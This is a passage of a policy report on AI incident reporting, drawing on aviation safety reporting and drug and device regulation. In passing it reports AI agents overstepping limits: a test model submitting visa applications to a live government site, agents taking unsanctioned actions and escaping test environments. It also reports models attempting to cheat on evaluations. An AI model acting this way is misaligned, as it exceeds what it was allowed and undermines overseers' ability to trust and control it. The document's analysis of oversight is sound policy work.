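These figures measure what reached the public. A company could monitor its system carefully or file a confidential report without either appearing in the news. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that the database probably misses problems that companies found and fixed themselves, which would inflate the share found by outsiders. "Non-compliant" does not mean that anyone broke the law, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents did not take effect until August 2026, after the study came out, and the sample was not limited to the EU.

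The gap between 87.5% and 5.3% is less impressive than it looks. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 incidents is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem, which they don't discuss, is that their coding for the monitoring rule used the detection method as one of its two signals, so an incident that the company found itself was more likely to count as compliant. Their claim that 99.6% of incidents lacked a data-protection impact assessment is also doubtful, because the GDPR article that requires one does not appear in their coding table. The study does show that public records rarely contain the evidence a regulator would need to judge a company's conduct, but it cannot establish how many companies behaved badly.

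### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Some of these gaps come from how governments design reporting systems. Wei and Heim studied nine US industries with established systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices designers have to make.

| Choice | Options | Example from Wei and Heim |
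|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies to account | Aviation has systems run by its regulator and others run by bodies that cannot punish anyone |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or others; a regulator or another body | Pesticide reporting involves farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not take both safety and rights reports |
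| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Some nuclear and aerospace systems appear to accept reports of flaws as well as incidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | By one estimate, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report file 90% of the reports in the FDA's MedWatch database |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identifying details from voluntary aviation reports |
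| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates |

The policy goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. People are more candid when a report can't hurt them, but holding a company to account requires naming and penalizing it. Wei and Heim find that few systems achieve both candor and accountability. The US aviation regulator addressed this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has identified hazards that no other source revealed.

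Copying it has proved hard. The US railroad regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. AI may be more like rail than aviation. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Wei and Heim looked only at US systems and did not compare benefits with costs, so their cases suggest what a government could build but don't prove that it would work for AI.

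By these measures, SB 53 awkwardly mixes learning with accountability. Its supporters defend it as a way to gather evidence for later policy. But its high harm thresholds and fines are typical of a system for holding companies to account, and a regulator would learn little about causes from its short reporting form.

### Whether near misses should be reportable

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). SB 53 almost certainly does not cover this near miss, but Anthropic reported it anyway. A White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately.

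Near misses are far more common than disasters, so there is more to learn from them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Arnold and Llerena say a government would find out about a mass-casualty disaster even without a report. They would require developers to report stolen models and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, as well as events that reveal unexpected dangerous abilities or security failures.

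They also think SB 53 puts reporting and investigation in the wrong order. To know whether it must report, a developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen, but often only an investigation could answer those questions.

The main objection is that low-value reports would overwhelm the authority. If the 300-to-one ratio held for AI, an agency that received ten reports of harm a year could also expect 3,000 reports of near misses. Models also often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena themselves quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report each attempt, officials could easily overlook the one that reached another company's servers. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident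 at an AI company.

Other industries filter large numbers of reports in tiers. Local systems collect everything and pass on only what has wider lessons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have a national system before it joins the international one. An AI developer could likewise log every attempt to cheat and send the authority a periodic summary. It would file individual reports only for events such as a model reaching outside computers without permission or somebody stealing the model's weights. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic and aggregated reports for less urgent events. Where a fast report would get in the way of fixing the problem, they would accept a brief notice first and the details later. They would also let regulators change the list of reportable events as some become well understood.

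The weakness of filtering is that the developer decides what to pass on, and companies exploit vague definitions and exemptions. Kesari found that where state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. It is much easier to tell whether a model entered another company's computers without permission than whether it used deception, so a developer would find it harder to justify not reporting the intrusion.

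A wider duty could also tempt companies to look less hard for problems or keep fewer records. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by skipping the assessment.

The worry about being swamped with reports is a good reason not to make every near miss reportable, but a much weaker reason not to require reports of a short list of serious events. Few companies train frontier models, and the EU's code of practice already calls for its signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they hurt nobody. A California law with such a list would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, though the state might still have heard about it from Hugging Face first.

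## How a reported incident becomes a binding rule

A reported incident leads to a binding rule only after six steps. Someone has to sort the report, investigate the incident, find out whether the hazard recurs and draft a requirement. An authority with the legal power to impose the requirement then has to do so and enforce it.

In 1974, US airlines had no shared way to report incidents, which is the first step toward a binding rule. That December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the reporting system that grew out of the crash. The United pilots reported their mistake and the company warned its other pilots, but nobody told TWA.

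### Triage

Whoever receives the reports has to decide which need urgent action, which belong with another agency and which can wait. That takes staff who understand the technology. NASA has run US aviation's voluntary reporting system since 1976. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It also sends both kinds to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), along with reports of urgent hazards, from which it removes the names. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the system's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Analysts also phone people for missing details. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, found that about 16% of reports needed such a call and the analysts reached about 70% of those people.

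Triage fails when an agency has too many reports to read or too little information to sort them. California risks having too little information, because its form does not have to include a question about what caused the incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list triage among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

Reports can also go to the wrong agency. Wei and Heim describe how the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point, then passes each to the right body. A single contact point would suit AI, since different agencies might handle incidents involving the same model, such as a leak of medical records and a break-in at a bank.

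### Investigation

An investigator needs access to records and to the people involved to find out why an incident happened. It also helps if the investigator did not write the safety rules, because the rules may be part of the cause. A 1974 law separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make safety rules or punish airlines for breaking them. The department must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, but it may reject the recommendation. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records that the NTSB recommended an incident reporting system after the TWA crash and that the FAA responded in April 1975.

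Separating investigation from regulation has practical benefits. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make the regulators look bad, while the NTSB has less reason to. The NTSB also lets outside experts and affected companies take part in investigations, and companies join partly to see the evidence. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents the way the NTSB does.

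An investigator of AI incidents would have a harder time collecting evidence than the NTSB, which can recover the wreckage and the flight recorders after a crash. The evidence of an AI incident is mostly on the developer's servers, so the investigator would need the power to demand it and a rule against deleting it. Investigators can't rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Wei and Heim describe car makers that answered defect investigations by the US road safety regulator with denials and misleading language. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem it had said was not a safety issue.

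### Finding that a hazard recurs

One incident may be a fluke, so the regulator looks for others like it. Sometimes counting them is enough to show that the hazard recurs, without statistical analysis. For example, Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned actions across ten test runs, and that developers disclosed similar events that summer.

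Drug regulators have a harder problem. They receive huge numbers of reports, and many patients fall ill for reasons unrelated to the drug they took. To decide which patterns deserve a closer look, regulators use the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)]

For a drug, *a* is the number of reports that link it to a particular reaction and *b* is the number of all its other reports. The letters *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs. Here is the calculation with invented figures for an AI model:

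| | Unauthorised access to computers | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other models | c = 30 | d = 2,970 | 3,000 |

Unauthorised access accounts for 12 of the 200 reports about Model X (6%) and 30 of the 3,000 reports about other models (1%), so the PRR is 6. A common rule in drug safety treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The figures for Model X easily meet all three conditions, with 12 cases and a chi-squared of about 36.

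A signal is only a reason to investigate, since Model X's main customers might be security companies that use it to probe computers. Unlike the incident rates that regulators would like to calculate, the PRR does not require knowing how much people use each model. It can also be unaffected by under-reporting. If Model X's developer reports only half of its incidents of every kind, *a* and *b* both halve and the ratio is still 6.

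The calculation assumes that people are as likely to report this kind of event, relative to other kinds, for Model X as for the other models. AI reports may well violate that assumption. Even if the number of computer break-ins by Model X stays at 12, the ratio would rise to 24 if the developer stopped reporting minor faults and *b* fell from 188 to 38. If Model X instead became popular with the public and attracted 1,000 more complaints about wrong answers, the ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear. Publicity can also distort the figures, because a developer that reads about a rival's escaped agents will search its own logs for escapes and report more of them.

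The PRR also misses any failure that all models share. If unauthorised access made up 6% of every model's reports, Model X's ratio would be 1, however dangerous the behaviour was. The escapes of 2026 were this kind of problem, because they occurred at several developers at once.

Inconsistent incident definitions are another problem. Drug regulators code reactions with a standard medical dictionary, but Dixon and Frase found that the two main public databases of AI incidents classify harm in conflicting ways. Under California's law, the state collects reports of only a few kinds of serious incident, so it would have almost no ordinary reports to use as *b* and *d*. The ratio would be more useful for the thousands of milder complaints users send to developers, if a regulator could get them in a common format.

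### Drafting a requirement

The regulator, or a standards body working with it, then has to turn the finding into a requirement that a developer can follow and an inspector can check. For escaping agents, the rule might require developers to run hacking tests on machines with no internet connection, and to stop a test when an agent tries to escape. "Keep test environments secure" would be too vague to enforce, and a rule to fix the software flaw that the last agent used would be too narrow, because the next agent will find another.

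NASA screens for practicality before it issues an alert. According to Eisenbraun, its early alerts required credible reports, a risk that came from something other than negligence, and a technically feasible solution. One alert led an airport to resurface a runway that was slippery in the rain. But NASA does not draft rules. Charles Billings, one of the founders of NASA's reporting system, thought that the people who run such a system should let others choose the remedy, because remedies raise questions of cost and feasibility on which the system has to stay neutral.

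The people drafting a rule may never learn what the incident analysts know. NASA reduces this risk by searching its incident reports on behalf of agencies that are writing rules, usually answering within two weeks. An AI regulator would need a similar service and engineers of its own. Otherwise, only the developers will know whether a draft rule would work.

### Legal authority

After the TWA crash, the FAA ordered airlines to fit large jets with a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA did not need a new law because Congress had already given it the power to make safety regulations.

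Most AI reporting schemes fail to turn incidents into binding rules because the agency that receives the reports has no power to require anything. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, could read ten reports of the same failure, understand the cause and still be unable to order a repair. New York's new office will be better placed because it can adopt regulations, although the RAISE Act mentions additional reporting requirements, not safety requirements for models.

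The gap is common elsewhere. In the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacks the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to conduct evaluations. Bans in these jurisdictions mostly cover what people do with AI and seldom what a system can do, so regulators usually can't enforce them until harm has occurred.

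Legislators can reasonably hesitate to let an emergency-management office write engineering rules for AI. It is an odd place for that work, and elected representatives may want to make such costly decisions themselves. But this causes delay, because each lesson then needs its own statute, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it passes. As a compromise, legislators could give an agency power over a named subject, such as the security of test environments, and leave the details to regulation. In the United States, the grant would have to be explicit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that federal courts should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

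### Enforcement

An enforcer needs a way to discover violations and a penalty large enough to deter them. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just passes the law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. Enforcement is also harder when evidence stays hidden. Wei and Heim report that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects out of public view.

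Heavier penalties and more inspectors would help, but they can also discourage the first step, reporting, because a company or employee who expects a report to lead to punishment has a reason not to write it. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

### How US aviation protects people who report

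The FAA first tried to collect voluntary reports itself in 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed the scheme. Eisenbraun traces their distrust to an earlier study of near-collisions, whose participants believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA then turned to NASA. According to NASA, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and grants protection from penalties, while NASA sets the system's policy and runs it.

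The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the program protects people who report incidents. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy, then deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA does not ask who they are. A federal regulation also bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents.

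The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The pilot must also have sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

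Under the 1976 rules, one timely report could shield everyone involved in an incident. In 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing this "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it hindered enforcement. Aviation groups objected, and Bond compromised. Today the waiver covers only the person who filed the report. Reports still rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 a year by 1997. Growth in air traffic may explain part of the increase, but people evidently will report without blanket immunity.

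In a 1979 review of whether the programme had made flying safer, the FAA's answers were largely negative, although pilots and other users pointed to significant benefits.

### India's plan

India proposes a similar separation for AI. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a government-appointed committee, recommend a national database to which companies, public bodies and individuals could report AI incidents confidentially and "without the threat of penalties". Analysts would look for patterns and pass them to policymakers. Sector regulators would continue to enforce existing law, as the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) confirmed. The committee also expects that India may make some voluntary safety measures mandatory as evidence builds up.

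India's promise to those who report incidents is weaker than the one in aviation. The FAA has bound itself by regulation, whereas India's guidelines are recommendations, so a company that relies on them cannot be sure that a regulator or a court will never see its report. The committee also suggests that police and other law enforcement agencies could help decide how to use the reports to assess risks to sensitive sectors. That use is sensible, but it may not reassure people who are deciding whether to report a mistake.

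India may soon have a chance to put the protection into law. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described a renewed debate in September over binding oversight and independent testing after the year's incidents with AI agents. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that the government now says India may need a dedicated AI law.

### Whether protection lets developers off

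The FAA's 1979 complaint applies with more force to AI companies because a careless pilot shares the danger with the passengers, while a developer that saves money on security puts most of the risk on other people. The threat of a penalty may be what makes caution worthwhile for the developer. If filing a report removed that threat, a company could neglect security and rely on reporting to avoid punishment.

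A faithful copy of the aviation rules would protect developers less than this suggests, because it would exclude accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. It is harder to decide whether a company broke a rule deliberately than whether a pilot did, since a pilot either knew about the altitude limit or didn't. Before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team had seen a warning sign that the leaders handling a related problem had not heard about. If OpenAI had applied for a waiver, a regulator would have had to decide whether the company "knew" what one of its teams knew. The rule should probably assume that it did, or companies would gain from keeping their leaders uninformed.

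Anonymity also has greater drawbacks in AI than in aviation. Aviation organisations agreed to support NASA's system only after the FAA promised to remove the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft from the data. An AI regulator that removed the names of developers and models could not calculate a PRR for any model. Hiding the names might not work anyway, because so few companies train frontier models that rivals could often guess which one had filed a report.

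In *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, an article on Legal.io, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that plaintiffs could use mandatory reports in lawsuits against the companies that filed them. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a nonprofit that supports a federal database, replies that taking part can help a company prove that it acted with reasonable care. Both can be right, because a report's effect in court depends, as it should, on whether the company promptly fixed the problem it reported. US law offers a partial model in its treatment of the NTSB's accident reports, which plaintiffs seeking damages cannot use as evidence, though they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways.

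The case for protection is strongest for individual employees and for near misses, where the authority would otherwise receive no report. It is weak for serious incidents that a company must report anyway, because the public would give up penalties in exchange for information the law already requires. The proposal Jeanmarie supports divides reports along these lines. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but could choose whether to report near misses and lesser failures. Wei and Heim found that one system rarely achieves both learning and accountability, which is a good reason to run the two channels separately, with a body like NASA in charge of the voluntary one.

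### After a rule takes effect

A rule based on the first few incidents will probably be wrong in some way, so the regulator needs to keep receiving reports after the rule takes effect. Suppose a law requires developers to run hacking tests on machines with no internet connection. If an agent escapes from a developer that followed the rule, the rule is too weak and the regulator should tighten it. If the developer ignored the rule, the regulator should enforce it before rewriting it. The reporting form therefore needs a question about whether the developer was complying, which California's form is not required to include.

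Aviation regulators have tightened rules this way. The warning device that the FAA required after the TWA crash detected only the ground directly below the aircraft. In 1995, an American Airlines jet equipped with one hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, because the warning came too late for the crew to climb clear. In 2000, the FAA ordered airlines to switch to a system that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain ahead.

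Relaxing a rule is harder, because a lack of incidents may mean either that the danger has passed or that the rule is preventing incidents. Records of near misses can help regulators tell which. If isolated machines blocked 500 escape attempts last year, the rule is preventing escapes. If capable agents made no attempts in two years of closely monitored tests, the regulator could consider a cheaper requirement. Often it will need evidence from outside the reporting system. The FDA restricted the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 2010 over fears that it caused heart attacks, eased the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial, and removed the last special requirements in 2015. A fall in reports could not have justified easing the restrictions, because restricting a drug reduces the number of people taking it and so the number of reports.

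Somebody also has to be responsible for reopening the rule. A legislature can set a review date or let a requirement expire unless the regulator renews it with new evidence. People who file reports need to see results, or they will stop reporting. By about 2002, NASA had sent roughly 4,000 safety alerts and was mailing a monthly bulletin of lessons to more than 80,000 pilots, controllers and others. Developers that report to California can expect an anonymised annual summary.

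## Medicines and medical devices: how approval before sale came about

Drug regulation, the usual model for an AI approval rule, did not grow out of incident reporting. The United States required a safety check before sale in 1938 but did not require reports of adverse reactions until 1962. For medical devices, it required checks from 1976 and reports from 1984. Britain introduced voluntary checks and voluntary reporting for drugs in 1964, and made the checks compulsory in 1971.

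### The United States from 1906 to 1938

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs, but only once they were on the market. The act also made companies list eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium and alcohol, on the label, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history published by the FDA. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the act did not ban false claims of a cure. Congress responded the next year by banning false claims meant to defraud the buyer.

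Intent to defraud was very hard to prove. In the mid-1930s, the FDA seized Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made of milk sugar and a plant called horsetail, which some patients were taking instead of insulin. The maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched a sample of these with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The maker still won because the court decided he had not intended to defraud anyone. An AI law that only holds developers to their own safety plans has a similar weakness.

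A drug disaster in 1937 changed the law. The S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, and its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. No law required toxicity tests. The company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", starting in early September.

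On October 11, doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association (AMA) that patients were dying. A New York doctor alerted the FDA three days later, and the agency put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the drug. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The FDA could seize the drug only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to seize it.

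Doctors found this problem within about six weeks without any reporting law, but no law required testing the medicine before sale. A few simple animal experiments would have exposed the poison, and medical journals had already published evidence that the solvent damaged the kidneys.

A bill to replace the 1906 act had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, an account of the 1938 law. After the deaths, legislators added a section on new drugs with little discussion, and President Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938.

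According to Junod, the 1938 act required a company to submit evidence of safety and then wait 60 days, which the FDA could extend to 180. If the agency did not object in time, the company could start selling. The FDA therefore had the right to see the evidence before sales began and the power to block them. The agency now describes the act as requiring approval, which is less exact than Junod's account.

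### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The FDA's power to block a drug before sale had its best-known success with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Age* describes how Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug, despite pressure from the company, because she judged its safety data incomplete. In 1961, doctors in other countries linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The Stationery Office's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), a British government review, puts the total at about 10,000 cases worldwide, more than 500 of them in Britain.

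The American result depended heavily on one sceptical reviewer. If Kelsey had missed the deadline, thalidomide could have gone on sale without anyone at the FDA deciding that it was safe. The drug still reached some Americans because the company had sent samples to thousands of doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that it was experimental. Junod reports that more than a dozen affected babies were probably born in the United States as a result. The 1938 check applied only to marketing, and the FDA had not yet used its power to regulate experimental drugs. An AI law that applies only at public release would leave the same gap for models that developers use internally or share with chosen partners.

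Congress again had a bill waiting. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1958, at first about its profits. When companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, attention turned to how poor much of that research was. The FDA's chief lawyer, William Goodrich, recalled that companies would hand samples to a doctor and submit a letter saying that eight patients had taken the drug and "all got along fine". Kefauver's reforms stalled until the thalidomide story broke, then passed almost immediately.

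According to an FDA presentation, it is not obvious why thalidomide, a safety problem, led to a requirement to prove that drugs work. This probably happened because the requirement was already being debated. A disaster can lead legislators to pass whichever bill is ready, even if it fits the disaster poorly, which is a good reason to work out the details of an AI safety law before an emergency.

US Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) ended the automatic right to sell a new drug. The government had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and the company could not sell without approval even if that deadline passed. Officials had to refuse a drug if tests showed it was unsafe or if they had too little information to tell whether it was safe. The company also needed "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified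 experts.

The same act authorised the government to require companies to keep records on approved drugs and submit reports meant to help officials decide whether to withdraw an approval. If a company repeatedly or deliberately failed to report, the government could withdraw the approval for that reason alone. Losing the right to sell a successful drug is a much greater threat than California's maximum fine of $1 million, so approval made the reporting duty easier to enforce.

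*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) cites this history to argue that reports of adverse events are a critical first step towards regulating AI. The history is weak support for that order, because even in the paper's account the safety check came 24 years before the reporting duty. The paper argues more convincingly that many AI risks depend on how people use a model and may appear only after release. Animal tests, by contrast, would have shown that diethylene glycol was poisonous before any patient took it.

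### Britain's voluntary start

Before thalidomide, Britain had no formal system for checking the safety of medicines. In April 1963, the government accepted expert advice to set up a committee that would review each new drug before clinical trials and again before general sale, and collect information on adverse effects. Two of the experts dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough, according to Hansard (1963), the parliamentary record. The government replied that legislation would take time and that drug safety should not wait for it.

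The Committee on Safety of Drugs had no legal powers, but the industry agreed not to sell a new drug without its clearance. Companies mostly complied. According to Hansard, early in the scheme the health ministry could find only one case of marketing without referral to the committee, involving two new formulations of a standard drug. The health minister told Parliament that, by February 1965, the committee had rejected ten drugs and had no evidence that anyone had sold them (Hansard, 1965).

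*Red taping drugs*, an admiring 1970 article in The Spectator, reports that the committee took less than three months on average to decide whether a drug could go on sale. The committee's medical assessors phoned companies about problems instead of waiting for the next meeting. The article explains that companies obeyed because any firm that defied the committee would have forced the government to legislate. Voluntary AI testing could work the same way, but only while developers believe that refusing would lead to a law.

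Reporting began a few months after the reviews. On May 4, 1964, the committee's chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for prompt reports of any condition that a drug might have caused. Doctors did not have to prove the link, and ministers promised never to use the reports to discipline them. In its first year, the committee received up to 100 reports a week on yellow reply cards.

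The Medicines Act 1968 gave drug control a legal basis. From September 1, 1971, companies needed a licence, which required evidence of safety, efficacy and quality, as the minister David Owen explained in Hansard's *Drugs safety* (1976). Products already on sale received "licences of right" pending a later review. According to Hansard (1978), the voluntary committee's safety requirements had broadly matched those of the new licensing system, so companies already knew what to expect.

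In Britain, voluntary checks and reports came before a binding rule, which is closer than the American history to the path many people imagine for AI. But the reports did not cause the rule, because the government was already reviewing drug law with a view to legislation in April 1963, more than a year before the first Yellow Card. During the voluntary years, Britain did develop a working review system and experienced people to run it. Dunlop became the first chairman of the Medicines Commission, which the 1968 act created.

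Approval did not make the Yellow Cards redundant. The 2004 review notes that companies may have tested a new medicine on as few as 1,500 people when it receives a licence. Suppose it causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. The chance that nobody in the trials suffers the reaction is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,500 ≈ 86%

If a million people then take the medicine, about 100 of them will have the reaction. Doctors' reports can reveal harm this rare, which trials of a practical size can't detect. In 2000, Britain suspended the stomach drug cisapride after Yellow Cards helped identify serious effects on the heart.

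### Devices and clearance by similarity

The 1938 act gave the FDA authority over medical devices but did not require a check before sale. In 1970, a government committee under the cardiologist Theodore Cooper recommended sorting devices into three classes by how much regulation they needed, as the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) recounts. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments only in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, had caused widespread alarm. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, notes thousands of reported injuries, and the FDA says concern about the device spurred on the law.

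Under the amendments, class I devices, such as bandages, must meet only general rules on matters such as manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet standards or other special controls. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, normally need approval based on evidence that they are safe and effective.

A manufacturer can avoid full approval by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. Congress intended it as a temporary measure while the FDA classified existing devices, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), but it became a major part of the system. Under the 1990 definition quoted in that report, the new device must have the same intended use as the older one. It must also have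 either the same technological characteristics or different ones, with evidence that it is as safe and effective as the older device.

The weakness of 510(k) is that a manufacturer can show its product is equivalent to an older device that may never have passed a safety test. Congress let devices from before 1976 serve as the starting point. DePuy's ASR, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, reached US patients through 510(k). The company recalled it worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's line of claimed equivalents back more than five decades.

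Small differences between versions can also add up. Suppose 5% of the original devices fail, and each new version fails 10% more often than the one before. Detecting the difference between consecutive versions would require a large trial, but after ten new versions the failure rate would be 5% × 1.1^10, or about 13%.

In 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that 510(k) "cannot be transformed into a premarket evaluation of safety and effectiveness" while it relied on similarity to any earlier device. Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public’s Health* (2011), an industry blog post, quotes the finding. The committee wanted a new system, and the FDA rebuked it, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. The FDA still uses 510(k). There is a reasonable case for some shortcut,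 because a full clinical trial for every new handle or battery would cost a great deal and reveal very little.

AI developers would want a similar shortcut because they release new versions so often. A developer could argue that a model needs no new assessment because it has the same purpose and design as the last one. This shortcut would be riskier for AI models than for most devices, because the first models in the chain of comparisons went on sale without any government finding that they were safe, and later ones are often replaced before they build up much of a safety record. A new version with the same purpose can also have a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked, such as breaking into computer networks. A safer rule would compare each version with the last one that passed a full assessment and require new tests for the most dangerous abilities every time.

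The FDA made reporting mandatory for devices eight years after the 1976 amendments, in a rule published on September 14, 1984. Manufacturers and importers had to report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, but they knew only what hospitals told them. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals in 1990.

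### What made drug approval workable

A regulator can approve a product only if there is a convincing way to test it. For drugs, that test is the controlled trial, in which some patients receive the drug and others, the control group, do not. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether patients recovered because of the drug or would have recovered anyway.

In the most influential early trial, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, which justified choosing at random who would get it. Random assignment stopped doctors from giving the new treatment to their healthier patients, which would have made it look better than it was. Hill published the results in 1948, 14 years before Congress required controlled studies.

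Controlled trials were still far from routine. Junod cites an expert's 1951 estimate that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. Robert Temple of the FDA told Bren, a writer for the agency's magazine, that most people did not know how to run a controlled trial when the 1962 law took effect. Congress therefore acted before the whole industry could meet the standard, but it could point to a method that had already worked, and researchers broadly agreed on what a better trial would look like.

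They also needed endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures, such as survival or a fall in blood pressure. If companies could choose an endpoint after seeing the results, almost any drug could look successful. By the 1960s, researchers were choosing patients by standard criteria and using objective measurements such as blood tests. They often kept both doctors and patients from knowing who had received the drug.

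Bommasani and colleagues point out that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, whereas medical policy can rely on randomised trials. A test can measure whether a model helps a novice with a biology task, but there is much less agreement on how that result relates to the chance of an attack.

In the early 1960s, the FDA also knew less about good trials than other government bodies did. The 1962 law made it reassess every drug it had let onto the market since 1938, this time for effectiveness. In 1966, it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 expert panels to rate the claims made for each drug. Junod calls the work an invaluable education for FDA officials.

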